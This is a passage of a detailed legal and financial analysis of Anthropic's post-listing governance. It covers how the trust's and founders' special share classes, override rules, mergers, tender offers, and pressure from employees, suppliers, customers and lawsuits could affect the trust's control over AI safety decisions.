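| Majority of founders and of all Class E votes | Fails | Fails |

If the rule required five founders and only four agreed, the Class F share might also have no valid instruction. It is unclear whether the share would then follow the Class A vote, as it generally does when the founders reach no majority. If it did, public investors would control half of the general vote in a dispute about the trust, which was designed to keep such decisions out of investors' hands.

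Employees are a sensible choice as the deciding voters. They know more than outside stockholders about whether six weeks of testing finds anything that two weeks would miss, and many joined because of the company's mission. But they work for the people who would be asking them to vote yes, and many own shares or options that would gain value if a profitable model came out sooner. How well this works depends largely on how the company hands out the votes and whether employees can vote in secret.

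### After the founders

If the Class F share ends while the Class T share remains, the trust keeps its four seats, and the Class A holders elect the other three and decide general matters. The founders would have little voting power by then. If they had given away 80 per cent of their shares, all seven together would hold only about 4 per cent of Class A. The strategic partners still could not vote their Class N stock, but they could sell it to funds that would get one vote per share. Class N makes up more than two-fifths of the company, so such sales could nearly double the number of Class A votes.

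The board would also switch to the staggered three-year terms that KSL described, with about a third of the directors up for election each year. Many companies once adopted staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect every director annually.

On a seven-member board, the staggered groups of directors would have two, two and three members. If each group included one of the three seats that Class A elects, funds that wanted faster releases could win one seat at each of the first three annual meetings. They would then have three of the seven directors, one short of a majority. The staggered terms therefore delay investors who could not take over the board anyway unless they also got rid of the Class T share.

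The weak point is therefore the override, and nobody has reported what happens to it once the founders' share is gone. If the Class A holders take over that share, outside investors and employees could together remove the trust, and Anthropic would be more exposed to its investors than it was as a private company. If nobody takes it over, the trust could become almost impossible to remove, even if the trustees stopped doing their job. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, which suggests that he sees no easy way for investors to remove it. The founders' letter to investors, as Vonk reports it, says that their extra votes will pass to ordinary stockholders. Those votes cover general matters, and the letter doesn't settle what happens to the override.

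### If the Class T share ends or changes hands

Lichtenberg notes that the Class T share has no expiry date, so it remains after its original supporters leave unless someone ends it. The trustees cannot sell it, but an override might move it to another holder, as the old Charter's "Transfer Approval Threshold" seemed to allow.

Anthropic considered both possibilities in the S-1, and said it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", as quoted by Reuters. There are good reasons to want this, since by 2040 the trustees may be quarrelling, a government may have taken over model testing, or a better design may exist. But "flexibility" also covers the case that worries the trust's defenders, in which the trust has become expensive. The phrase doesn't distinguish that case from the others, so only the voting rule can.

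If the share simply ended, its four seats would presumably return to the general vote. Who gained them would depend on whether the founders' share still existed:

| | Class T share in force | Class T share ended |
|---|---|---|
| **Class F share in force** | Trust elects four directors, one of them with an extra approval; founders decide the other three | Founders would decide all seven |
| **Class F share ended** | Trust elects four; Class A elects three | Class A would elect all seven |

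The right-hand column is an inference from how the general vote works. If that inference is right, the founders have a personal interest in any vote to end the trust, because ending it would more than double the number of directors they choose.

A transfer could be worse than an ending, because the new holder would have the trust's power to replace most of the board without necessarily sharing its purpose. According to Reuters, Anthropic says directors would still have to follow the "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose", even if the holder of the Class T share were not bound by the mission. That is true, but it helps less than it appears to, because directors elected by an indifferent holder would owe the same balancing duty as the present ones and could meet it by deciding, after a proper discussion, that two weeks of testing was enough.

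The listing made it easier for stockholders to sue directors over that duty. Delaware normally requires plaintiffs to hold 2 per cent of a public benefit corporation's shares, but in a listed company shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less. At the offer price, $2 million buys about 24,100 Anthropic shares, which a small charity or a wealthy employee might own, whereas 2 per cent of the company would have cost many billions. Winning is as hard as before, because the courts generally defer to directors who were informed and had no personal interest in the decision. The duty would restrain a holder who wanted to ignore the public altogether, but would do little to stop a holder from giving the public less weight.

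### Founders as guardians

The argument for giving the founders this power starts from the fear of what investors would do with it. Anthropic calls the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and it can cite some of its decisions as support. It restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at cyberattacks, and it has not built image or video generators, although they would have sold. In their letter the founders kept the option of moving more slowly for safety, even if that put the company at a competitive disadvantage. They have stayed together since leaving OpenAI, and none of them can act alone, which makes the arrangement safer than one in which a single founder holds the votes.

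Investors had no comparable commitment. The funds that bought shares in November expect a return, and some must answer to pensioners if they do not get one. Four founders are a safer choice than a majority of Class A to decide whether a safety trust survives, at least for as long as they are the same people.

That comparison leaves out the reason for having trustees, who were supposed to check whoever ran Anthropic, including managers who sincerely believed that staying ahead was safer. Two of the seven founders are the chief executive and the president, and others hold senior posts. Each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and would still be worth about $4 billion after the promised gifts. Anthropic bars its trustees from owning its shares. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the company warns in its prospectus that the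 interests of the trust, Founder LLC and the individual founders may differ from those of other stockholders.

The founders' beliefs are a larger worry than their money. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to use its AI to build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. He also reads Anthropic as unwilling to slow down unless the rest of the industry does. People who believe this could come to see a trust that insists on six weeks of testing as a danger to the mission, and use the override believing they were right to.

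Investors do not always push against safeguards. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. For years, Mark Zuckerberg's extra votes had helped the company resist activist shareholders who raised the subject at its annual meetings. Evidence that founder control raises stockholders' returns is not relevant here, because the trust exists for people who own no stock. Lichtenberg cites figures compiled by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, in which technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4.

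Anthropic could have had most of the benefit without the conflict by letting the founders veto any attempt by investors to remove the trust, but not remove it themselves. The 2023 structure worked roughly like that for the co-founders, who could block the combined vote but needed a great many other votes to win it. Since the listing, if Mowshowitz is right, they need only their employees' votes. If the founders had only a veto, somebody else would have to be able to act when the trustees fail, and every candidate has a flaw. Investors want returns, a court moves slowly, and a government may have its own uses for the technology. Giving the founders a part in that decision is defensible, but letting four of them start the process and supply half of the approval would be much harder to justify. Requiring six or seven founders and two-thirds of all Class E votes would remove most of the objection.

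## Whether a sale or merger would end the trust's powers

A merger, like an override, could end the trust's control of the board. A buyer that pays more than a trillion dollars for Anthropic will want to choose the directors itself, and a Delaware merger can cancel a class of stock as it transfers the company. If the board agreed to such a deal, the founders might not need the employees' votes to get rid of the trust.

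Anthropic states on the cover of its S-1 that the Class T stock has no vote on matters submitted to stockholders generally, and a merger is such a matter. Published accounts of the Charter describe the trust's power over board seats and its right to advance notice of some transactions, but none describes a veto over a sale.

### A sale that the founders want

If a large technology company offered 40 per cent more than the listing price of $83 a share, in cash, the value of each founder's stake would rise from about $20 billion to about $28 billion. The founders may also have a better reason than money to accept, such as a promise of more computing power than Anthropic can afford alone. The trustees own no shares, so they would gain nothing from the higher price.

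Before stockholders can act on a merger, Delaware requires the directors to approve the agreement and declare it advisable, normally by a simple majority. If the founders' three directors favour the sale, they need one more vote. The trustees can replace any of the three directors they choose on their own, so the deciding vote would probably be cast by the seventh director, whose appointment also needs the nominating committee's consent.

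If the seventh seat is empty and the board splits three against three, the chief executive's second vote could approve the deal. According to loops, the September 2026 Charter still contains the clause granting that vote. However, the clause's exception for conflicts of interest would probably apply to a chief executive who has been promised a job by the buyer.

Once the companies sign, the trust has much less room to act. Courts can order a party to complete a merger it no longer wants, although they rarely do. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's newsletter, describes a case in which Verisk agreed to buy AccuLynx for $2.35 billion and then tried to terminate the deal. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, ordered Verisk to close, and the state's Supreme Court affirmed the order in October 2026. Courts can also order a seller to close. Merger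 agreements often let the seller's board accept a higher bid, but new directors normally could not cancel a deal just because they cared more about safety testing than their predecessors did.

The stockholders vote next, and a merger needs a majority of all outstanding votes. The Class F share carries that majority on its own, so the sale could pass even if every Class A holder opposed it. Amazon and Google would have no vote on their Class N stock, because Delaware gives non-voting stock a separate vote on certain charter amendments but not on mergers. Class E may have a say, depending on whether a sale is one of its "limited matters". If the Charter lets stockholders act by written consent, Founder LLC could approve the merger within hours of the signing, as controlling stockholders of other companies have done.

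The founders did not have this power in the first draft of the S-1. According to The Legal 500, that draft contained no founder share, so ordinary voting stockholders would have decided a sale. Now those stockholders decide only if the founders deadlock and the Class F share follows the other votes. A deadlock would probably favour the buyer, because hedge funds often buy shares slightly below the offer price after a bid becomes public, and they profit only if the deal closes. The founders may need more than a simple majority among themselves to approve a sale, since Libnanews reports a higher threshold for some decisions.

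The founders would face another obstacle if they kept their own stakes while everyone else took cash. Bain Capital is doing this with its stake of about 39 per cent in the sale of Surgery Partners. The Legal 500 calls that sale a controller transaction "in all but name", and a special committee with its own banker and lawyers negotiated the price. Delaware protects such a deal from most legal challenges if an independent committee and a majority of the other stockholders' votes both approve it. Anthropic's founders would want that protection, and the trust's directors would be natural choices for the committee.

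#### When the trust would hear about it

The trustees have to replace a wavering director before the board signs a deal, so they need early notice. The 2024 Charter requires five days' notice before a transfer of half the voting power, which might help. loops found a notice rule for majority transfers in the September 2026 Charter too, and guessed that it was meant to let the trust intervene through its directors.

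Five days' notice is long enough for the trustees to remove a director and elect another, if they have a candidate ready. But a merger converts existing shares into cash, and a buyer's lawyers could argue that Anthropic is not selling or transferring any stock. The rule would also be nearly useless if it required notice only five days before the closing, months after the signing. Morley and colleagues describe notice of "key actions by the board", which suggests that the trustees should hear before the directors vote. They were describing the 2023 structure, and nobody has reported whether the listing changed it.

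### How a merger cancels a class of stock

In the usual form of takeover, the buyer sets up an empty subsidiary and merges it into the target company. The target survives, and the merger agreement specifies what happens to each of its old shares. If Anthropic were bought this way, the agreement could convert every Class A and Class N share into cash and cancel the Class F and Class T shares without payment, since neither has economic rights. The buyer would own all the new stock, and the agreement would replace the Charter with one that had no Class T.

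Delaware's separate class vote does not stop a merger from ending the trust's powers, because it comes from the part of the statute on charter amendments. Mergers fall under a different part, which has its own vote. The courts treat the two parts as independent, so a company that properly follows the merger rules need not also satisfy the amendment rules, even if the result is the same.

In the earlier example, a company has 900 ordinary shares and 100 preferred shares that pay a $10 dividend. The ordinary stockholders could not amend the charter to cut the dividend to $2 if most of the preferred holders objected. They could instead have the company merge with an empty subsidiary, on terms that exchange each preferred share for a new one paying $2. Unless the charter gives the preferred stock a separate vote on mergers, the 900 ordinary shares are enough to approve the merger.

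The preferred holders can protect themselves with a clause in the charter, and two Delaware cases show how much depends on its wording.

In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1989), a Chris-Craft subsidiary held preferred stock in Warner, which was merging with Time. Warner's charter required the consent of two-thirds of that preferred stock before the company could amend, alter or repeal charter provisions in a way that hurt the stock's holders. The merger turned the shares into preferred stock of Time, and Chris-Craft claimed a right to vote on it. Chancellor William Allen ruled against Chris-Craft because the clause covered only harm from changes to Warner's charter, and any harm here came from the conversion of the shares in the merger.

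In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), Avatex planned to merge into Xetava, a subsidiary it had created. The merger would have turned Avatex's preferred stock into common stock and ended the preferred holders' special rights. Their clause resembled Warner's, but it covered the amendment, alteration or repeal of charter provisions "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The Delaware Supreme Court held that those words gave the preferred holders a vote, because the merger would eliminate the charter that protected them.

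Not all drafters learned this lesson. In 2002 the venture firm Benchmark Capital tried to stop a merger that ranked its preferred stock in the credit card company Juniper below a new investor's. The Court of Chancery refused to block the deal because the clause protecting Benchmark's stock did not clearly mention mergers.

### What the Class T terms would have to contain

The protections in Anthropic's old Charter look weaker when one considers a sale or merger. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, read the 2024 version as forbidding Anthropic to disempower the holder of the Class T stock until the trust chose to convert it. In October 2026, loops reported that under the Charter as amended the month before, converting the Class T share into ordinary stock still required both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes.

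The trustees would argue that cancelling their share in a merger is a conversion without consent. The buyer would reply that the clause covers only conversions under the Charter, while a merger cancels the share under the statute. The buyer would add that the ban on taking away the holder's powers ends when the stock ceases to exist. After *Warner*, the buyer has the better argument unless the Charter mentions mergers. Delaware courts also expect a charter to state special rights like these clearly, so any ambiguity would count against the trust.

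To close the gap, a clause might bar Anthropic from ending or reducing the Class T stock's right to elect directors, "whether by amendment, merger, consolidation, conversion, sale of assets or otherwise", without the trust's written consent. It should protect the right itself as well as the Charter's text, because a merger can leave the Class T share in place but make Anthropic a subsidiary of a company whose directors the trust does not elect. To cover that case, the clause would have to require the buyer either to give the trust an equivalent power over the buyer's board or to get the trust's consent to the sale.

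The Charter may well contain some of these words. Lawyers for venture investors have used them routinely since *Avatex*, and the trust's designers included two partners at a law firm that advises many start-ups, who are unlikely to have overlooked such a well-known problem. On the other hand, a veto over any sale would matter a great deal to someone buying shares, and neither the S-1's cover nor any published account mentions one. Investors in 2023 also probably insisted on being able to sell the company one day.

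The most plausible arrangement is that the trust can block a merger staged only to remove it, like the one in *Avatex*, but not a genuine sale to an outside buyer. This is a guess about what careful lawyers would draft and investors would accept. If it is right, the trust's defence against such a sale is its power over the board.

### A bid that the founders reject

According to UA.News, which relayed a CNBC report on the S-1, Anthropic warned investors that its structure could make it harder to complete an unwanted merger or tender offer, or to remove directors. The warning concerns deals that Anthropic's leaders oppose. If the founders liked a deal, they could approve it with the same 50.1 per cent of the vote that would let them defeat an unwanted one.

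A hostile bidder cannot merge with Anthropic without the board's approval, so it would have to start with a tender offer, a public offer to buy shares directly from their holders. Delaware law does not require a board resolution or a stockholder vote for a tender offer, because each holder decides alone whether to sell. The bidder could also buy Class N stock, which generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer.

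If every holder except the founders accepted the bidder's offer, the bidder would own most of the company's economic value but less than half of the general vote, and it could not elect any directors. Delaware's takeover statute bars a holder who reaches 15 per cent of the votes from merging with the company for three years, unless the board approved in advance or one of a few exceptions applies. Anthropic could have opted out of that statute, but it has little need of its protection.

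If the founders also sold their shares, they would fall below the minimum holding and the Class F share would lapse about eighteen months later. The bidder would then cast every general vote and elect three directors, while the trust still elected four. To complete a merger, the bidder would have to get the agreement of one of the trust's directors or use whatever override remained. Founders who only wanted to cash out therefore could not give a bidder control of the company through a tender offer. In this case, the Class T share protects the mission better than the Class F share does.

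#### Twitter's directors and the price

Twitter had neither kind of share when Elon Musk bid for it in April 2022. Its board adopted a defence that would have diluted his stake if he bought much more stock, but less than two weeks later it accepted his offer of $54.20 a share, about $44 billion in total. When the merger closed that October, all the directors lost their seats and Musk became the only member of the board.

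When the board of an ordinary Delaware company sells it for cash, the courts expect the directors to seek the best price reasonably available. Ortutay reports Stavros Gadinis's view that Twitter's directors could not have turned Musk down. His reasoning is probably right, but his conclusion is too strong. In *Air Products v. Airgas* (2011), the Court of Chancery let a board hold out against a cash offer well above the earlier market price because the directors believed in good faith that the company was worth more. Twitter's directors might have refused on the same ground if they had believed Twitter was worth more than Musk offered. They had little room to refuse a price they considered fair because they thought the buyer was wrong for the public.

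The directors of a public benefit corporation can turn down a bid for reasons other than price, and Anthropic's board would have to weigh what a buyer intended to do with Claude. If the bidder planned to drop outside testing altogether, the directors could reject a bid at a 40 per cent premium for that reason, and a stockholder who sued them would have to show much more than a lost profit.

Directors who wanted to sell could also accept the offer, on the grounds that the buyer's computing power would do the public more good than six weeks of testing. According to HeadTopics, Gadinis thinks the trust can hold Anthropic accountable on AI safety only up to a point. In a sale, the public benefit corporation form protects directors whom the trust has already persuaded, so the trustees' choice of directors matters more than the directors' duty to consider the public benefit.

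### Selling the models, or dropping the public purpose

Few companies could afford to buy Anthropic, and competition authorities would examine any attempt by one of them to do so. A sale or licence of its technology is more likely than a purchase of the whole company.

Delaware requires a board resolution and a majority of the outstanding votes for a sale, lease or exchange of "all or substantially all" of a company's assets. The founders could supply that majority too. Smaller sales need no stockholder vote, and the courts read the phrase narrowly. In the 2004 *Hollinger* case, the court let a newspaper group sell its Telegraph titles in London, roughly half of its value, without a stockholder vote. Anthropic could probably sell one model or a block of computing contracts without a vote. An exclusive licence of all its leading models would be more likely to need one, because little of the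 business would be left.

An AI company can transfer most of its business without being sold. In 2024 Microsoft paid the start-up Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models, and hired two of its three founders and most of its staff. Inflection remained a separate company with its own board, but much of what had made it valuable had moved to Microsoft. If Anthropic's founders and researchers left on similar terms, the trust would still elect a majority of Anthropic's board, but Anthropic would no longer build the most advanced models.

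The trust might receive notice of such a deal, since loops found that the Charter covered the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. But a non-exclusive licence leaves the model with Anthropic and may not count as a transfer. Even if the trust received notice, its directors would have to insist that the full board decide.

The buyer could also try to acquire the trust's power separately. The trustees cannot sell the Class T share, but a contract about how they vote it could be as useful to the buyer as owning it. Anthropic's lawyers seem to have thought of this. According to loops, the September Charter said that the trust's entry into the stockholders' Voting Agreement did not count as a transfer of its stock. The lawyers would have needed that exception only if a promise about votes might otherwise count as a transfer. The agreement is not public, but loops thought it might bind the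 trust to elect directors in certain ways.

Giving up PBC status is legally the simplest step. Until 2020 Delaware required a two-thirds vote before a PBC could drop its public purpose or merge into a company without one. Now a board proposal and a majority of the outstanding votes are enough, unless the company's charter requires more. Veeva Systems, a listed company that makes software for drug companies, became a PBC in 2021 and could use the same procedure to go back.

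For Anthropic, the founders' shares could again be enough to carry the stockholder vote. The trust would probably have no class vote, because the change would leave its right to elect directors intact. The directors it elects could refuse to propose the change, but after a merger a new owner could write a charter without the purpose.

| Route | Who must approve under Delaware's default rules | The trust's defence |
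|---|---|---|
| Merger | Board, then a majority of outstanding votes | Its directors, and a veto only if the Class T terms cover mergers |
| Tender offer | Each holder who sells | It keeps its four seats |
| Sale of substantially all assets | Board, then a majority of outstanding votes | Its directors |
| Smaller sale or licence | Board or management | Its directors, and notice if a capable model changes hands |
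| Loss of PBC status | Board, then a majority of outstanding votes | Its directors |

### A mission board inside a larger company

To win over the founders, the staff or a regulator, a buyer might agree to keep the trust. Anthropic would become a subsidiary, but the trust would still use its Class T share to elect most of Anthropic's board. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's has had a similar arrangement since Unilever bought it in 2000.

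Ben & Jerry's was sold despite strong defences. Its founders held stock with extra votes, and its charitable foundation held a special class of preferred stock with its own vote on certain mergers. A veto protects a mission only if its holder is willing to use it, and holders are most likely to consent to a generous offer that comes with a promise to preserve the mission.

Unilever promised Ben & Jerry's an independent board that would choose its own successors and guard the brand's social mission. For two decades the two sides kept their disagreements private. In 2021 the board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that several American states then sold Unilever investments from their pension funds, and that the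 company lost $20 billion to $26 billion in market value over the following months. The decision on Israel can't explain all of that loss, since Unilever's shares also fell sharply in January 2022 after it bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer business.

Unilever overruled the board in 2022 by giving the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream. It later dismissed Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, and the brand accused it of punishing him for supporting its activism. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in 2025. Unilever then spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. That December, Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit for the independent board, which disqualified its chair, Anuradha Mittal. At the start of 2026, the board still existed but was in a dispute with Magnum, its second owner, over who could sit on it.

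Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, conclude that guardians like Ben & Jerry's independent directors can harm investors and defeat their own mission. The directors tried to stop sales in Israel, and the licensee ended up with a permanent right to make them. Fried told Gioino that the directors "could do whatever they wanted" and were hard to remove. Later events don't fit that description well. The directors could provoke Unilever, but Unilever controlled the licences, the chief executive and eventually the choice of who owned the brand.

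A surviving Class T share would be stronger than the Ben & Jerry's board in one respect, because it would let the trust elect most of the company's actual directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. But Anthropic would need far more money from its owner than an ice cream brand does. A parent company that disliked the six weeks of testing could avoid a fight with the trust by training the next model in another subsidiary, with its own engineers and chips, and leaving the trust in charge of Anthropic.

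## Pressure from investors, customers and staff that needs no vote

Employees, suppliers and customers can leave the trust with little to control without buying Anthropic, because a board has little power if the people and computers the company depends on go elsewhere. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive, and he returned within days after most employees threatened to leave for Microsoft.

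### Five days at OpenAI

At that time a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's commercial arm, and the nonprofit's directors had no duty to increase investors' profits. On 17 November they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. No investor or employee could overrule them. Five days later Altman was back, and two of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were leaving the board.

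The directors gave the public almost none of their reasons for removing Altman. Toner testified in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that they had acted on a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). Mira Murati, the technology chief who briefly replaced Altman, shared some of these complaints but wanted him to stay, and she pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

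Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, Gioino writes. Such a threat is usually weak, because anyone who resigns alone gives up a salary and perhaps some shares while the company carries on. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, removed most of that cost by offering every employee a job, and Altman returned after that announcement (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, acknowledged under oath that he had offered up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others over. If that sum covered the whole staff, it came to about $38 million each. OpenAI's shares might be worth little once most employees had gone, so staying became the riskier choice even for someone who agreed with the board.

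Nadella denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman. Microsoft was a defendant in the lawsuit and had reason to play down its part. Daily Tribune's *Musk-OpenAI clash pulls in Microsoft* (2026) relays a New York Times report that he acknowledged helping Altman return. His denial may still be accurate, because Microsoft had offered to hire all of OpenAI's staff and did not need to demand anything.

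The clearest evidence of why the board gave way comes from Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. He voted to remove Altman, then signed the letter calling for his return because he feared that the company would be destroyed. His stake in OpenAI, worth about $5 billion by November 2025 according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), may also have influenced him. But his stated reason would have moved even a director who owned nothing, because if the researchers had gone to Microsoft, the directors would have kept their seats but lost all influence over how those researchers built AI. The remaining directors instead discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, but Sutskever was not enthusiastic and the merger did not happen.

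The staff's threat to leave, which Microsoft's offer made credible, put the most pressure on OpenAI's board. Venture capitalists pressed the board too, but withholding money takes months to hurt a company, and the staff could have left within a week. Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who studied Ben & Jerry's, told Gioino that the directors got the opposite of what they wanted, since Altman stayed and the board members who cared about safety left. That outcome gives Anthropic's trustees a reason not to start a similar fight.

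### What Anthropic's general counsel answered

Anthropic's investors and customers spent that weekend asking Brian Israel, its general counsel, whether the same thing could happen there. TIME reported that he told them it could not. Dario Amodei said Anthropic's checks and balances made it much harder. A spokesperson told TheWrap (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*) that the trust itself could not dismiss any Anthropic employee. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, expected more stability than at OpenAI but thought a repeat was possible.

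The investors wanted to know whether a few directors could suddenly dismiss a successful chief executive. In 2023 Israel had a good answer, because the trust elected one of the five directors. That answer is weaker now that the trust elects four of seven, although one of those four needs the nominating committee's consent. A majority of the board can dismiss Amodei, regardless of who elected its members.

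The second half of the OpenAI story matters more for judging the trust as a safeguard. Israel was reassuring people who feared a reckless board. His reply gives no reason to think that a careful board could hold out, for example if the trust's directors insisted on six weeks of outside testing while management, staff and customers all wanted two.

Anthropic's structure gives the trust one advantage over OpenAI's board in resisting this kind of pressure. OpenAI's directors chose their own successors, so when they agreed to leave they also bargained over who would control the company. If Anthropic's Class T directors resigned under pressure, the trust could fill their seats with people who held the same view. Anyone who wanted the board to give in would also have to get the trustees to give in, and the trustees own no shares.

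### Staff with listed shares

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), nearly seven times as many as OpenAI had in 2023. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) reported 1.77 billion outstanding stock options and up to 2.95 billion shares set aside for a new equity plan. At the closing price of $126 on 4 December, the shares under option were worth about $223 billion, before subtracting the exercise price. A $10 fall in the share price would cost the holders $17.7 billion, an average of about $3.3 million per current employee. The true average is lower because executives and former employees hold some of the options.

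An employee of a private company can usually sell shares only when the company arranges it. Anthropic's employees can watch the price all day and, once the usual restrictions after a listing have ended, can sell whenever the company's trading rules allow. An employee who has already sold $5 million of stock can afford to resign on principle, for example if the company drops a safeguard. But employees who still hold shares can work out the same day how much a decision by the trust's directors has cost them, which gives them a financial reason to oppose decisions that lower the price.

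Repeating Microsoft's offer would be expensive for a rival, since $29 billion is only about an eighth of the value of the shares under option. But hiring just a few hundred researchers who know how to train the next model would hurt Anthropic badly, and the options the rival had to replace would lose value as people left.

The staff might also take the trust's side. OpenAI's employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation that nobody explained. If the trustees could show that the last four weeks of testing had found a dangerous fault in an earlier model, some employees would presumably stay because they believe in the company's mission. They would be much harder to persuade if all seven co-founders said the trustees were wrong.

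### Suppliers and the cost of computing

Mowshowitz put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion when the S-1 came out in October. The amended filing of 2 November raised the figure to $895.4 billion, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. About $69.8 billion of that falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and about $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. Three of the four largest suppliers that Hindustan Times lists also own Anthropic stock:

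| Supplier | Commitment | Stake in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion, in equipment leases | Bought Class N stock at the listing |
| Google | About $121 billion | 13.7% of all stock |
| SpaceX's AI unit | Up to $120.5 billion | None reported |
| Amazon | About $110 billion | 14.7% of all stock |

Anthropic plans to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on Google's chips and more than $20 billion with Advanced Micro Devices. The total excludes both deals because neither has a fixed dollar amount.

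A supplier is unlikely to switch off Anthropic's computers, because doing so would break a contract, lose one of its largest customers and damage its own investment. Suppliers have more influence over the next contract. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and when demand exceeded its bookings in the third quarter, it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. Google, Amazon and SpaceX all develop competing models, and each can decide how quickly to help when Anthropic runs short again. But Anthropic depends less on any one supplier than OpenAI did in 2023, when it relied on Microsoft for both computers and money. Broadcom, Anthropic's largest supplier, accounts for only 18 per cent of the commitments.

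The payments put pressure on the board even if no supplier mentions a safeguard, because they fall due whether or not Anthropic releases its next model. The pressure depends on how long a delay lasts. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing and private placement brought in about $118 billion more before costs. The total, about $250 billion, is more than three times the first year's commitments.

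Anthropic would need roughly another $198 billion from customers or investors to meet the commitments due before the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of $16.96 billion, the company would collect about $288 billion over the four and a quarter years until then. That would leave about $90 billion for salaries and everything else, which is tight but possible.

Four more weeks of testing would not threaten the company. Even if every customer stopped paying during that time, Anthropic would lose about $5.2 billion, and in practice customers would keep using the older models. A year without a new model, while rivals released new ones, would be far more dangerous, because revenue might shrink and nearly half of the commitments fall due after 2030. Management could then argue, with figures, that the trust's caution was endangering the company.

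### The share price

Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 offer price on 24 November and reached a low of $73.85 the next day, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. By the close on 4 December they had risen about 70 per cent from the low.

Anthropic's share price affects what the company can do. To raise $50 billion by selling new shares, it would have to issue about 397 million at $126 each, or 677 million at $73.85. A lower price also makes it more expensive to pay staff in stock. Directors can therefore feel pressure when the price falls after a decision, even though no stockholder can reverse the decision.

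So far investors have not punished Anthropic for delay. On 30 November Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would postpone training its next large model by six weeks to make sure it developed the model safely. The shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, and *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), an article on a German stock market site, says that investors took the delay as a sign of strength. The same article lists other causes, including Anthropic's entry into the MSCI world indices, which obliges many funds to buy the stock. Because several pieces of good news coincided, one day's rise is little evidence of how investors viewed the delay itself. Amodei also chose this delay himself, and investors might react differently if trustees imposed one on a chief executive who publicly opposed it.

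### Customers

Customers can leave faster than investors can. During OpenAI's crisis, companies that had built their products entirely on its GPT-4 model looked for a second supplier, and Anthropic was one of the firms that benefited. A dispute over a safeguard at Anthropic could lead those customers to move their business back to OpenAI.

No single buyer seems able to dictate terms by its spending alone. More than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million in the year to September 2026, according to Financial Express, and around 250 brought in at least $10 million. Governments can press in other ways, as the Pentagon dispute showed. The more general danger is that many customers gradually move to a model with fewer restrictions. Sarah Kreps of Cornell asked Ortutay whether American companies would rethink their guardrails as they compete with open-source Chinese models that are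 likely to answer anything. A slow loss of customers is hard for trustees to resist, because there is no ultimatum to refuse and the commercial case for loosening the restrictions grows slightly each month.

### Lawsuits

Stockholders can also sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty. Since the listing, plaintiffs have needed only $2 million in shares rather than 2 per cent of the company, so a charity that wanted more testing could sue.

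The trust probably could not sue alone. Its single Class T share is far less than 2 per cent of the outstanding stock, and the share has no market value because the trustees cannot sell it. The trustees would have to find other stockholders to sue with them.

A plaintiff who qualifies to sue can realistically win only a court order that blocks a decision or makes the board take it again with better information. Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations treats directors as having done their duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that some person of sound judgement would approve. Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict, so a charity could not disqualify the founders' votes for a two-week test just because they hold billions of dollars of it. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails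 to balance the interests properly has not acted disloyally or in bad faith, and companies commonly protect their directors from paying damages for anything less serious. A fund that thought six weeks excessive would face the same standard, so the statute also protects cautious directors.

Investors who lost money because a company misled them can sue under federal securities law. They need no minimum stake, and thousands of buyers can join one class action for damages. In 2026 stockholders sued Microsoft, alleging that its leaders had praised its AI products and its partnership with OpenAI while it fell behind other developers, according to Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy*. A plaintiff who claims fraud must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement. Buyers in a public offering can also sue over a serious error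 in the registration statement, without proving that the company intended it. If there was such an error, someone who paid $83 for an Anthropic share and sold at $73.85 could claim at most $9.15.

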